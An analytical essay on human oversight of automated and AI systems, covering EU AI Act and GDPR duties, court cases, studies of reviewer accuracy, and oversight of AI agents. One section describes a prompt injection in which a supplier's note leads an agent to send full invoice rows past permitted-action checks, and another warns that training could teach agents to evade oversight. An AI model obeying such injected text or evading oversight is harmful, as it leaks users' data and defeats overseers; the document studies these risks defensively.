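The Act divides responsibility for oversight between the provider, which develops a system and puts it on the market, and the deployer, the organisation that uses it. Before the sale, the provider must build oversight measures into the system where technically feasible, specify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

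Under the European Commission's *Article 26*, the deployer must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. It must also follow the provider's instructions, monitor the system and keep the logs it controls for at least six months. If it has reason to think that the system presents a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider and the authorities and suspend use. Knight Capital's staff had no such instruction when their trading system failed, though Article 26 does not specify which employee should decide to suspend use.

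The provider does not know how many recruiters the deployer will hire, and the deployer may know little about how the software produces a score. If the provider's instructions call for five minutes on each application and the deployer gives one recruiter 600 applications a day, reviewing each day's applications would take 50 hours. Article 26 leaves deployers free to organise their own resources, but this deployer would have trouble showing that it had followed the instructions or given its overseer the necessary support. According to IAPP's *EU AI Act shines light on human oversight needs*, how closely people followed the instructions will matter if the system causes harm.

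The legal duties fall on organisations. Authorities can fine a provider or deployer up to €15 million or 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover, whichever is higher, with a lower ceiling for smaller companies. The Act sets no fine for the employee who oversees the system, but it does not stop the employer from blaming that employee.

### The postponement to 2027 and 2028

No one has to comply with Article 14 or Article 26 yet. Both would have applied from 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, came into force six days earlier and postponed them. They now apply from 2 December 2027 to systems with a use listed in Annex III and from 2 August 2028 to products covered by Annex I. The stated reasons were late technical standards and member states' slowness in setting up their supervisory authorities. The amendment left the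 wording of both articles unchanged.

Systems already on the market by the relevant date are exempt until their design changes significantly. One unit sold by then is enough to exempt later copies, so a company that sells the first copy of a hiring program in November 2027 can keep selling the same version without meeting Article 14. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design has not changed.

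The amendment also relaxed a general duty to train staff. Companies previously had to ensure that employees who worked with AI understood it well enough, but now only have to take measures to support that understanding. Overseers of high-risk systems will still need training under Article 26.

### When a score counts as a decision

Since May 2018, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) has given people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it affects them legally or in a similarly significant way. A company may still make such a decision if a contract requires it, a law authorises it or the person explicitly consents. If the company relies on a contract or consent, the person can demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision.

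On 7 December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union made it harder for companies to avoid the rule on "solely" automated decisions by putting an employee at the end of the process. The case concerned the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused someone a loan after receiving information from SCHUFA. The applicant asked the agency what data it held, and SCHUFA disclosed the score and a general outline of its method but withheld the details as a trade secret. It argued that it only supplied information and that lenders made the decisions.

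The Court held that producing the score was itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. According to the German court that referred the case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. The Court also wanted to close a gap in protection. If only the lender's refusal counted as the decision, SCHUFA would not have to give the explanation required for an automated decision, and the lender could not explain the score because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated it.

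In Parasuraman and colleagues' terms, SCHUFA had automated the analysis and left the decision to a person, but the analysis usually settled the outcome. A recruiter could have every ability on Article 14's list and still agree with the software 99 times in 100. She might then count as an adequate overseer under the AI Act, even though the software's ranking could still count as an automated decision under Article 22. The Court did not say how often a person must depart from a score before the score stops being decisive. The number of departures would be poor evidence by itself, because a reviewer might be right to agree with a very accurate score.

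In April 2023 the Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined the quality of human review in the cases of drivers whom Uber had removed from its platform for suspected fraud. Uber said that employees had reviewed the automated findings, but the court found their part in the decisions little more than symbolic. Uber had not shown that these employees were qualified to judge the cases, and they had not spoken to the drivers.

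### Green's case against relying on overseers

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (Green, 2021) examines 41 such policies. Green argues that they depend on people reliably noticing and correcting an algorithm's mistakes, which the evidence suggests people cannot do. In his view, the requirement then makes matters worse, because an agency can defend a faulty or controversial algorithm by pointing to the person who has the final say, and the fault itself receives less attention.

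An American case illustrates the concern. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consider COMPAS, a commercial program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, even though its maker kept the method secret. The defendant, Eric Loomis, had received a six-year prison sentence. The court required written warnings about the program's limits and said that its score must not determine the sentence. The court thus relied partly on the judge's discretion to justify using a tool that neither the judge nor Loomis could examine.

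Green also argues that oversight rules shift blame from the agency and the software's seller to the employee at the end of the process. That employee did not choose the software or set the workload. The safety driver in Tempe, the only person convicted over that crash, was in the same position. The AI Act's fines fall on organisations, but an organisation can still respond to a complaint by blaming its overseer for missing the error.

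As an alternative, Green proposes institutional oversight in two stages. An agency would first have to justify using an algorithm and show with empirical evidence that any planned human oversight works. The public would then review the justification through a democratic process, and the agency could adopt the algorithm only if the justification won approval.

Article 27 of the AI Act is a partial equivalent of Green's proposal. Public bodies and some private deployers must assess a high-risk system's effect on fundamental rights before they first use it, and must describe their oversight measures. They do not have to prove that the measures work or ask the public for approval. Green's proposal is stricter and puts the burden of proof on the organisation with the power to choose. It would be slow, and because it was designed for governments, it would need changes before it could apply to a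 private bank or employer. Approval can also become a formality, as the signed statements about Knight Capital's controls did.

### How well overseers correct AI

Green's argument depends on whether people are poor at correcting algorithms. In *When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (2024), Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues at MIT combined 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. Each measured the performance of people alone, of an AI system alone, and of the two together. The experiments yielded 370 effect sizes, expressed as Hedges' g, the difference between two averages divided by the typical spread of the results.

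| Human and AI together, compared with | Average effect (g) |
|---|---|
| People alone | +0.64 |
| Whichever was better alone | −0.23 |
| The better one, where that was the people | +0.46 |
| The better one, where that was the AI | −0.54 |

In one experiment on detecting fake hotel reviews, people working alone were right 55 per cent of the time, the AI alone 73 per cent and the two together 69 per cent. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81 per cent of the time, the AI 73 per cent and the two together 90 per cent. People seem to be useful for correcting an AI when they are better at the task than it is, which fits Bainbridge's argument about plant operators.

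This is a problem for Article 14, because organisations often buy an AI system because it outperforms their staff. But the averages do not settle whether oversight is worthwhile. An overseer who slightly lowers overall accuracy might still prevent a rare disaster, and most of the experiments measured accuracy rather than harm to people's rights. The AI systems tested also date from 2023 or earlier. If newer ones outperform people on more tasks, the last row of the table would apply more often.

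The European Commission's research centre tested human oversight as a safeguard against discrimination. *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination* (2025), by Alexia Gaudeul and colleagues, reports an experiment in which 1,400 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany made hiring or lending decisions with advice from an AI system. Some used a system that discriminated, and others used one programmed to be fair.

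The professionals were as likely to follow the discriminatory system as the fair one, so their oversight did not prevent the discrimination. With the fair system, their choices showed less gender bias, though their own prejudices still had an effect. In later interviews, participants said they put their company's interests ahead of fairness and lacked guidance on when to override a recommendation.

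Better training might help, but discrimination is often invisible in a single case. Suppose a program rejects 40 per cent of qualified men and 50 per cent of equally qualified women. Each rejection may look reasonable to the recruiter who reads it. But among 1,000 such men and 1,000 such women, the program would reject 100 more women than men, which an analyst could find quickly by comparing the totals. To catch this kind of fault, an employer needs someone to examine the statistics as well as someone to check individual applications.

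A regulator also has to decide what would prove compliance. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes methods ranging from simple checklists to expensive experiments on whether oversight works. A checklist could confirm that the recruiter has had training and has an override button. An experiment could add recommendations known to be wrong and count how many she rejects, much as Anthropic's vendor did with dangerous commands. The experiments described in this report suggest that a system could pass the checklist and still fail an experiment of this kind.

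### Someone to contest the decision with

Accuracy is only one reason to involve a person. In *Humans in the Loop* (2023), the legal scholars Rebecca Crootof, Margot Kaminski and Nicholson Price distinguish several purposes, including correcting errors, protecting the dignity of the people affected and having someone to hold accountable. Even a system that is accurate on average can get individual cases wrong, and a person who has lost a job or a loan needs someone who can listen, explain the decision and change it.

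A reviewer who hears an objection also has an advantage over one who only watches a screen. If a credit agency has mixed up two people with the same name, for example, the score may look normal to the lender's employee, but the applicant can see at once that the unpaid debts belong to someone else. The experiments mostly tested people who had to find errors by themselves, so they provide little evidence about reviewers who receive new facts from the person affected. Such reviewers also usually have more time because the decision has already been made.

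This defence supports a right to appeal better than it supports having someone look at every output. An appeal works only if people know about the decision, have the energy to object and reach someone with the authority to reverse it. Article 26 requires deployers to tell people when they use an Annex III system to make or help make decisions about them, but not to name the overseer. A successful appeal also corrects only one case, and the faulty software is still used to decide others. Green's prior approval could stop a bad system from being used, which is a reason to have both prior approval and a right to appeal.

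Goldenfein's *Three legal forms of human oversight of AI and ADM* distinguishes laws that require a person as a final decision-maker, as a system operator or as a "supply chain input", and argues that discussions go wrong when they treat these as one thing. The roles differ in the person's relationship to the organisation that controls the technology and in the consequences when something goes wrong. Article 22 of the GDPR seems to call mainly for a final decision-maker, and Article 14 of the AI Act for a system operator. An employee hired to monitor software may have neither the time nor the authority to reconsider someone's case.

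Goldenfein also describes oversight as a management tool that lets organisations balance compliance, efficiency and liability. This makes Green's worry about blame more plausible, because an organisation can choose an arrangement that protects itself. But Goldenfein also criticises researchers who draw general conclusions from highly stylised experiments, and the same caution applies to the evidence that supports Green.

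### Applying the duty to AI agents

An AI agent can take many actions between human checks. *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini, Smith and colleagues, 2026) finds that agents meet the Act's definition of an AI system, and that the legal duties that apply to them depend on what they do rather than how they work internally. An agent that screens job applicants is high-risk, but a coding agent ordinarily is not, so its developer includes permission prompts by choice rather than because Article 14 requires them.

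In *Regulating AI Agents*, Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026) consider the Act's oversight provisions ill-suited to systems meant to work largely without people. In their view, the Act assumes that a system's risks stay fairly stable after release and that each company involved has a clear role. With an agent, one company may train the underlying model, another may build the agent and a third may use it. The company using the agent has to supply the overseers, but it may know the least about how the model behaves.

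Nannini and colleagues also note that an agent's behaviour can drift as it adapts. They conclude that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the Act's requirements if nobody can trace that drift. They warn that reinforcement learning, which trains a system by rewarding successful behaviour, could teach an agent to evade oversight.

Suppose a recruitment agent reads 1,000 applications overnight and sends 900 rejections before the office opens, too early for the recruiter's stop button to prevent them. The provider could instead make the agent hold every rejection until a person releases it. At two minutes each, checking them would take 30 hours, or nearly four working days for one recruiter. If the employer would not pay for that, the agent could send fewer rejections or people could check only some of them. Article 14 allows either arrangement because it requires oversight measures to match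 a system's autonomy and risks, but the provider can tell little from it about which would be enough.

Official guidance has been slow to fill that gap. Nannini and colleagues found that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published nothing specifically on agents. The technical standard covering human oversight was still a confidential draft, and the standards bodies aimed to finish it in the last quarter of the year. The Future Society, a think tank, predicted in a report that the standards would probably not deal fully with the risks from agents. Gardhouse and Oueslati reached a similar conclusion, but both work at The Future Society, so this is not independent confirmation.

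The July amendment lists "Agentic AI" among the technologies for which outside assessors can seek authorisation, but adds no rule on how to oversee it. Because of the postponement, officials have until December 2027 to explain what the duty means for an AI agent used in recruitment. If an agent reaches the market before then, private employers can keep using it without following that explanation, as long as its design does not change significantly.

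## How the cases divide decisions by speed and function

The seven cases differ in how long people have to respond, how many decisions they face and what happens after a mistake. The table gives typical conditions for each. Its entries on target lists rely on +972's account, which the Israeli military disputes.

| Case | Time to respond | Volume | Human role | Last word | Reversible? | Who set the limits |
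|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Aircraft collision avoidance | Seconds | Rare alerts | Carries out the machine's instruction | Pilot | The manoeuvre, but not a collision | Regulators, manufacturers |
| Weapons | Patriot: about a minute. Target lists: often days | Patriot: few. Target lists: up to 37,000 people | Approves each action, or watches | Operator or commander | No | Programmers, commanders |
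| Electronic trading | Far less than a second per order, minutes to shut down | Millions of orders | Sets limits, then watches | Firm or exchange | Only if the exchange cancels the trade | Firms, exchanges, regulators |
| Automated driving | A few seconds | Rare emergencies in long drives | Watches, or takes over on request | Driver | No | Manufacturers, regulators |
| Coding agents | As long as the user likes | Dozens of actions per session | Approves, or leaves review to software | User or employer | Often, but not a leaked password | AI company, employer, user |
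| Muscle and brain stimulation | Muscle: tens of milliseconds. Brain: seconds | Continuous pulses | Wears the device, asks for changes later | Patient, or the machine with a fixed timer | Settings, but not a movement | Researchers, clinicians |
| High-risk AI under EU law | Usually hours or more | Thousands of decisions | Monitors, and can override or stop | Overseer | Often, on appeal | Developer and user organisation |

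People formally have final authority in nearly every row, even where they have too little time to use it. In every row, other people also set limits on the machine beforehand, often months or years earlier.

### Layered control

Engineers call this arrangement layered control, in which a slow layer sets goals and bounds for a faster one. *Towards a Theory of Control Architecture* (Matni, Ames and Doyle, 2024) describes a common three-layer version found in aircraft, robots and many other systems. The slowest layer decides where to go, the middle layer plans a path, and the fastest adjusts the controls many times a second to stay on it. The fastest layer has to use simple rules because it has so little time for each calculation. It reports back how far the system has strayed from the path.

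Nakahira, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *Diversity-enabled sweet spots in layered architectures and speed-accuracy trade-offs in sensorimotor control*, studied a similar division in people. Volunteers steered along a winding trail on a screen while a motor jolted the wheel. They could see bends coming and plan for them, but had to rely on reflexes for the jolts. When they faced both, their errors were roughly the sum of the errors from bends alone and jolts alone. This suggests that good planning doesn't make up for slow reflexes, although a second experiment, on the effect of delays, had only four participants. In the team's model, the delay that causes errors is

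*response time − advance warning, or zero if the warning is longer.*

A rider can therefore plan slowly on a fast trail if they see far enough ahead. Similarly, human oversight works as the slow layer only while conditions stay within the fast layer's bounds long enough for people to respond.

Suppose the cooling system in a room full of computers adjusts itself every second and can remove up to 100 kilowatts of heat. An engineer needs 20 minutes to notice a rising load and bring in more cooling. The load is now 70 kilowatts. If it rises by 1 kilowatt a minute, the system can remove the heat for 30 minutes, which is ten more than the engineer needs. If it rises by 3 kilowatts a minute, the system reaches its limit after ten minutes, and the room overheats for another ten before the engineer can add cooling. Adjusting the cooling more than once a second would not help. The company could instead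 install 130 kilowatts of capacity, arrange ten minutes' warning of heavy work, or make the computers shut themselves down at the limit.

Adaptive brain stimulation fits this pattern well, because Parkinson's disease usually progresses slowly enough for a clinician to revise the settings at the next appointment. The Patriot fitted it badly in 2003, because its firing rules did not suit the conditions over Iraq. Crews had a minute to apply those rules, and the Army needed far longer to change them.

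Layers also fail when the slow one lacks timely information about what the fast one is doing. The Zurich controller could not see the TCAS instructions, and Knight Capital's monitoring screen lagged behind its trading. Matni and colleagues leave uncertainty about the system out of their basic model and list it as an open problem. That omission matters for an AI agent because its owner usually cannot predict its behaviour as precisely as an engineer can predict an aircraft's.

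### Four grounds for a human decision

Two papers list features of a task that should determine who does it. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), from Google DeepMind, includes how serious a failure would be, how easily someone can check the result, whether the effects are reversible, and how far success is a matter of preference. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (Ghanem, 2026), on software security, adds the time available and whether an opponent can manipulate the information behind the decision. Together with the cases, these lists suggest four main reasons to give a decision to a person: the person has enough time to make it, the person knows more than the AI, it involves a contested value judgement, or its result is irreversible.

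A person who has enough time to make a decision may still not improve it. Vaccaro and colleagues' results suggest that people help mainly when they are better at the task than the AI system. Better knowledge is therefore a stronger reason than available time to leave a decision to a person. For example, a developer knows what a vague instruction meant, and a loan applicant can recognise a debt that belongs to someone else.

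More data cannot settle a contested value judgement, such as how many civilian deaths an army should accept or how an employer should weigh fairness against profit. Software can check whether a system meets its specification, but Ghanem argues that only the people the system serves have the right to decide what the specification should require.

Decisions with irreversible results need a person because nobody can correct a mistake later, but there is often too little time to involve one. Under Ghanem's rules, a machine may take an urgent action without approval only if the action is easy to undo or an independent check can confirm that it is right. Applied strictly, these rules would bar the Patriot from firing automatically, since an interceptor can kill a pilot and the battery had no reliable independent check. But letting a missile through can also kill people. Ghanem accepts that physical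 systems, where actions are often impossible to undo, need separate treatment.

It is therefore better to compare the harm from acting wrongly with the harm from waiting. When a missile is a minute away, both harms may be irreversible, so people have to decide earlier. When officers have days to check who a suspected militant is, waiting usually does much less harm than a wrongful killing.

Reserving irreversible decisions for people can also be a mistake when the machine has better information. A mid-air collision is irreversible, but asking a pilot at night to second-guess TCAS would add delay without adding information.

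A hiring program may predict job performance more accurately than a recruiter, but someone still has to define good performance and decide how much disparity between groups is acceptable. Managers can make these value judgements in advance and leave the ranking to the program. But then nobody considers whether the general rule suits an unusual applicant, which is one reason to let applicants appeal.

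### Permission in advance and audit afterwards

Ghanem proposes a way to combine human authority with machine speed. An accountable person defines a set of actions that the machine may take by itself, within stated bounds. Each action must be reversible quickly enough for the organisation to tolerate a mistake. The machine takes these actions immediately, and people audit them later. The machine needs approval before taking any other action, and may not take it if there is no time to wait.

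For example, a security program could block a suspicious internet address if the block expired automatically. It could install a repair on a few computers first if they would return to the old version after a fault. People would always decide whether to install the repair on more computers, replace the AI model or switch off a safeguard.

The potential gain in speed is large. Ghanem cites the final of a 2025 competition run by DARPA, the US defence research agency, in which programs working without human help found 54 of 63 planted security flaws and acceptably repaired 68 per cent of those they found.

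An international meeting on AI safety in Singapore in May 2026 led to similar but looser guidance. Because people cannot approve every step an AI agent takes, the guidance calls for human decisions at defined intervention points, chosen based on each action's risk, reversibility and sensitivity. People might approve some actions individually, watch others as they happen, review some in batches and use AI to help check them. Developers should build these options and make agents pause where a person must decide. The organisation using the agent should choose the combination, and whoever coordinates a group of agents should keep oversight consistent across it.

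The guidance also says people must be able to pause, redirect, stop and reverse an agent's work, using controls the agent cannot alter. A separate framework from Singapore's media and technology regulator lists four occasions for human approval: high-stakes decisions, irreversible actions, unusual behaviour and limits chosen by the user. Neither document says how many approvals one person can handle.

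Auditing actions afterwards can catch fewer errors than approving each one beforehand. Suppose an agent takes 1,000 actions a day, ten of them wrong, and a reviewer has 500 minutes. If the reviewer has to approve every action, each gets 30 seconds. A reviewer who caught 13.6 per cent of the errors, the rate at which Anthropic's testers refused dangerous commands, would stop one or two a day. If the reviewer instead audits 50 random actions, each gets ten minutes, but the sample would contain an average of one wrong action every two days. Ghanem predicts that audit will catch more errors than approval at high volume, but has not tested this. In this example, audit would catch fewer even if the reviewer never missed one.

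Audit is more useful for finding a recurring fault. The sample has about a 40 per cent chance of including at least one of the errors on the first day and a 92 per cent chance within five days, so the actions need to stay reversible for at least five days. Choosing the sample by risk would help, as long as someone can tell which actions are risky.

### When an action only looks reversible

The proposal depends on people classifying actions correctly. *Can You Undo It?* (Waghmare and Sufi, 2026) sets three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. Someone must have a full record of that state, the person or agent responsible must be able to restore it without anyone else's help, and no outsider can have seen or acted on the change. A deleted message fails the third condition if anyone has read it. Share trades usually fail the second. After the crash of May 2010, for example, only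 the exchanges could cancel them.

Waghmare and Sufi sorted 536 tools used by AI agents into five classes of reversibility. Sufi then rated 148 of them again, mostly by approving ratings that an AI proposed. The new ratings matched the originals for only 75 tools, and Sufi rated the actions of 67 others as harder to undo than before. This was not an independent check, and it does not show which ratings were right. But since two attempts to apply the same definitions agreed about half the time, an organisation should not assume that its own list of reversible actions is correct.

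Undoing an action can also cause new damage. In experiments, restoring a saved copy of a file erased changes that someone else had made since. Deleting a database table that an agent had created also removed a row added later. Because the database then matched its original state, a check that only compared the database before and after would have missed the loss.

An agent may be unable to detect whether its request went through. *UndoBench* (2026), a test of how well agents recover from faults, includes cases in which a remote computer carries out a request but the connection drops before the confirmation arrives. An agent that treats the request as failed and repeats it might send the same payment twice.

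These problems make testing essential, though they do not defeat the proposal. Before an organisation lets a machine take an action alone, it should try reversing that action under realistic conditions, including after other people have worked on the same material. Even a successful reversal restores only the system's state. If a program wrongly blocks a customer's card and she misses her train, unblocking the card does not undo the missed journey.

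### How permissions widen

*HAIF* (2026), a framework for teams that combine people and AI, addresses the concern that organisations under pressure to produce more "ratchet delegation upward". It proposes that teams keep a register of what they have delegated, why, and how well the AI has performed. It also proposes making it routine to take tasks back from the AI, so that nobody sees doing so as an admission of failure.

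The framework gives a plausible warning but little evidence for it, and the cases provide more. Many Claude Code users switched off its permission checks, Uber removed the second employee from its test cars, and the US Army cut its Patriot crews' training. Each change reduced effort immediately, while any resulting harm was uncertain and came later.

The Singapore guidance would let organisations relax approval requirements for agents that have proved reliable. This is reasonable for common, minor errors, but a good record is weak evidence about rare ones. If an agent completes 300 actions without a serious failure, then at the usual 95 per cent confidence level its true failure rate could still be as high as 1 per cent. For an agent taking 1,000 actions a day, that would mean ten serious failures. The record is even weaker evidence if reviewers approved those actions without reading them,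 or if the agent is about to start a different kind of work.

Ghanem would record who made each expansion of the permitted set. An expiry date would be a useful safeguard, because the agent would have to start asking again if nobody renewed a permission.

### Harmless steps that add up to harm

Checking each action against a list of permitted actions can also miss the effect of combining them. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who tells an agent to send an outside auditor only summary totals from some invoices. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the full invoice rows into a file, which it then asks to send to the auditor. Both the tool and the recipient are on the approved list, and the file's name is unremarkable, so nothing in the request shows that it breaks the user's rule.

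The team asked 80 volunteers to judge 12 requests each, half of them harmful. Each person used one of four displays:

| What the display showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact action as well | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The user's original rule and a full log as well | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
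| The same facts, arranged to show the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Most of the improvement came from giving people the missing facts. Arranging those facts seemed to help further, but with 20 people per display, the difference between the last two rows could be due to chance. The rearranged version, though the best display overall, did no better than the log when the violation depended on a connection running through several steps. People approved seven of 30 such harmful requests with either display. In real work, harmful requests are much rarer than one in two, so reviewers would probably pay less attention.

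Hossain and colleagues also built software that recorded where the contents of each file came from and blocked actions that broke the user's rule. In tests with one agent, it reduced runs that caused unauthorised effects from 52 in 120 to six, while completed harmless tasks fell from 104 to 100. On a separate set of 80 violations that depended on earlier steps, the software caught 69 with its full history and only 16 when it kept no running record.

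Waghmare and Sufi tested a simpler precaution on records of earlier agent runs. Once an agent had read any data, it had to ask for approval before sending anything to a destination not on an approved list. The rule would have triggered a request at all 29 harmful actions they could identify, compared with 18 under a rule based only on whether an action changed something. It caught the other 11 because it treated a visit to a web page as a possible way to leak data. Across 1,209 harmless runs, it added nine requests to about 1,900. Because the test used records of past runs, it cannot show whether a person would have refused the requests.

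These results support limiting the total effect of an agent's work as well as each action. Trading firms already cap their total exposure for the same reason. Totals are harder to define for information, because forwarding a single file can cause all the harm.

### Whether time, volume or understanding was the limit

Time was the main limit in aircraft collision avoidance, missile defence, the last second before the Tempe crash and the muscle experiments. More reviewers would not have helped, because the harm would have happened before they finished deciding. The remedies are to decide earlier, let a reliable machine act, or delay the harm, as a trading pause does. If none of these is possible, Bainbridge's last resort is not to build the system.

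Volume was the main limit on human oversight of coding agents, and it is likely to be for many decisions under the EU's AI Act. Tomašev and colleagues compare this to a manager's span of control, the number of workers one manager can supervise well. The number of agents one person can supervise likewise depends on the task and on how many errors the organisation will tolerate. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* recommends setting a maximum workload for each reviewer. When requests exceed it, the organisation should slow the agents down, pause the less important ones or add reviewers. Managers can also insert known errors to check whether reviewers still catch them.

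Managers often set the volume that their reviewers then struggle to handle, as +972's account of Lavender suggests.

Knight Capital's staff did not understand their system well enough to control it, and neither did the Patriot officer whose order to get ready led to a launch. Extra staff might have been just as confused. Such cases need controls with obvious effects, displays that show consequences, and permission to stop a system before anyone has worked out what is causing the problem.

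Decisions made by groups of AI agents are harder to understand because the reasoning is spread across several agents, even though each agent's log may be clear. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* treats this problem separately from overload. It recommends that agents pass work to one another in a fixed, readable format and that reviewers periodically reconstruct a finished task from the records. The organisation can then measure how accurately the reviewers explain what happened and how long they take.

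A remedy for one limit can make another worse. In Hossain and colleagues' experiment, the display that showed the combined effect of an agent's actions doubled the median decision time compared with the shortest prompt, so a reviewer could answer about 108 requests an hour instead of 221. An employer that adopted the better display would need about twice as many reviewers or would have to halve the number of requests.

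## Who is accountable when no one could have intervened

When a harm happens too fast for anyone to stop it, people still want to know who will answer for it. That can mean taking the blame, paying, explaining or putting things right, and in the cases so far these duties have often fallen to different people.

### Blame, liability, explanation and repair

To blame someone is to judge that they acted wrongly and had no good excuse. Legal liability means having to pay compensation or accept a penalty. A duty to explain means having to tell the people affected what happened and why. A duty to repair means having to remedy the damage and correct whatever caused it.

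Suppose a delivery van's brakes fail because of a hidden defect, and the van hits a parked car. The driver deserves no blame. The company's insurer may have to pay anyway, the company owes the car's owner an explanation, and the manufacturer should fix the same defect in its other vans.

*Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* (Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven, 2018) points out that strict liability, which applies without proof of fault, requires only a fairly simple causal link to the harm. Criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A court can therefore make a company pay for an accident that nobody could have prevented, but convicting an operator of a crime for it would be unfair.

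### Two arguments for a responsibility gap

In 2004 the philosopher Andreas Matthias argued that learning machines would cause harms for which no one could fairly take the blame. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for a machine's behaviour only if they can predict and control it well enough.
2. A machine that keeps learning while in use changes its own behaviour in ways that neither its makers nor its operators can predict.
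3. Neither its makers nor its operators therefore have the control that responsibility requires.
4. Nobody else has that control either, so no one is responsible for some of the harm the machine causes.

Matthias thought it unrealistic to give up such machines, so society would have to face the gap.

A machine that does not learn can still be unpredictable. Knight Capital's Power Peg was old, fixed code, yet it surprised everyone at the firm. People could fairly blame the firm because the surprise came from poor testing and careless installation. Whether there is a gap in accountability therefore depends on why nobody could predict the behaviour.

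Robert Sparrow's argument about weapons, published in 2007, goes further and ends in a prohibition:

1. It is wrong to fight a war with a weapon unless someone can justly answer for the deaths it causes.
2. For a weapon that chooses its own targets, the candidates are its designers, the commander who sends it out and the weapon itself.
3. The designers cannot justly answer for its choices, because they neither intended nor could predict them.
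4. The commander cannot either, because the commander's orders do not determine which targets it chooses.
5. The weapon cannot, because nobody can meaningfully punish a machine.
6. It is therefore wrong to use such weapons.

The claim about commanders is the easiest to dispute. A commander who knows that a weapon sometimes attacks the wrong target, and sends it into a crowded area anyway, has made a choice that people can judge. Sparrow had in mind weapons much more independent than the Patriot, which followed rules that programmers had written. His argument is strongest for a weapon whose errors follow no pattern that a careful commander could have learned.

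In 2021 Filippo Santoni de Sio and Giulio Mecacci divided the problem into four gaps, which the earlier cases help to illustrate.

| Gap | What is missing | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Culpability | Someone who can fairly take the blame | The market crash of May 2010 as a whole |
| Moral accountability | People who can understand and explain their own part in what happened | Knight's staff, who could not tell where the unwanted shares were coming from |
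| Public accountability | Officials who can explain a decision to the public | A judge using the COMPAS score, whose method was secret |
| Active responsibility | People who are aware of their duty to prevent harm, and able and motivated to carry it out | Uber's managers, who rarely watched the recordings of their drivers |

Matthias and Sparrow were mainly concerned with culpability. The other three gaps can exist even when someone is clearly to blame, and they are often easier to close. For example, better records would have helped Knight's staff, and Uber's managers could have watched more recordings.

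### Meaningful human control

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from the debate over autonomous weapons, where it became popular before anyone had defined it in detail. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven based their definition on a theory of ordinary human responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza (1998).

Fischer and Ravizza held that people are responsible for an action if they have guidance control over it. The process that leads to the action must respond to reasons, so that a strong enough reason against the action would usually stop it. Someone with a severe fear of open spaces lacks guidance control if they see strong reasons to go outside and help someone but are unable to do it. The process must also be the person's own. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin is responsible for the result because they chose to rely on chance,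 while someone who has been brainwashed did not choose the process that led to their action.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven extended both requirements to systems made up of people and machines. Responsiveness to reasons became a condition they call tracking, which a system meets if its behaviour responds to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts, and would have been suitably different if those had been different. They illustrate the test with a program that learned to tell photographs of wolves from photographs of huskies. It gave the right answers, but only because most of the wolves stood in snow. It would have labelled a husky in snow a wolf, so it was tracking the background and not the animal.

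The idea of ownership became a tracing condition, which requires that at least one person involved in designing or using the system be in a position to understand what it can do and what effects it may have. The same person must also understand that others may legitimately hold them responsible for those effects. People judge drunk drivers in a similar way: a driver may be incapable of driving safely at the moment of the crash but is responsible for having chosen to drink and drive.

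The tracing condition requires that one person both understand the system and accept responsibility for its use. Suppose the programmers of a weapon know its limits well but assume that the commanders are responsible for its use. The commanders accept that responsibility but, for lack of training, overestimate the weapon. Everyone may have acted in good faith, but Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven find a responsibility gap because nobody has both the knowledge and the sense of responsibility.

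Neither condition requires a person to be present when the system acts. Limits set in advance can be enough, and so can changes to the surroundings, such as separate lanes that keep automated cars away from cyclists. Meeting the definition does not guarantee good behaviour. If a commander knowingly uses an indiscriminate weapon for an unlawful attack, the weapon is under meaningful human control and the commander is guilty.

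Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven also argue that pilots who rely on collision-avoidance systems should check beforehand whether the system will allow them to do what they ought to do, and that its designers must make that check reasonably easy. At Überlingen, the Tupolev's manual made it unclear which instruction had priority. On this theory, much of the responsibility passes from the crew to the people who wrote and approved such documents.

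### Testing the Tempe car and Knight's trading software

The Uber car that killed Elaine Herzberg fails the tracking condition. The most important human reason it should have responded to was the need to avoid hitting anyone, wherever they were crossing, but its software made no allowance for pedestrians outside a crosswalk. It did respond to another human reason, the wish to avoid braking violently at false alarms, but gave it too much weight in the last second.

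The tracing condition is easier to meet in this case. Uber's managers had caught 18 drivers breaking the phone ban, so they could have known that some drivers were not watching the road. They had also chosen to put only one person in each car, and any company testing cars on public roads should expect to answer for what the cars do. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, also knew her job and its importance, though she had not designed the software or decided the staffing. The crash therefore does not look like a responsibility gap, because several people could have answered for it, even though the criminal courts dealt with only one.

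Knight's trading software also failed to track the firm's intentions. The firm wanted to fill each customer's order once and then stop, but the software did not respond when an order was complete. It did not respond to the firm's limit on unwanted positions either, which nobody had connected to the software.

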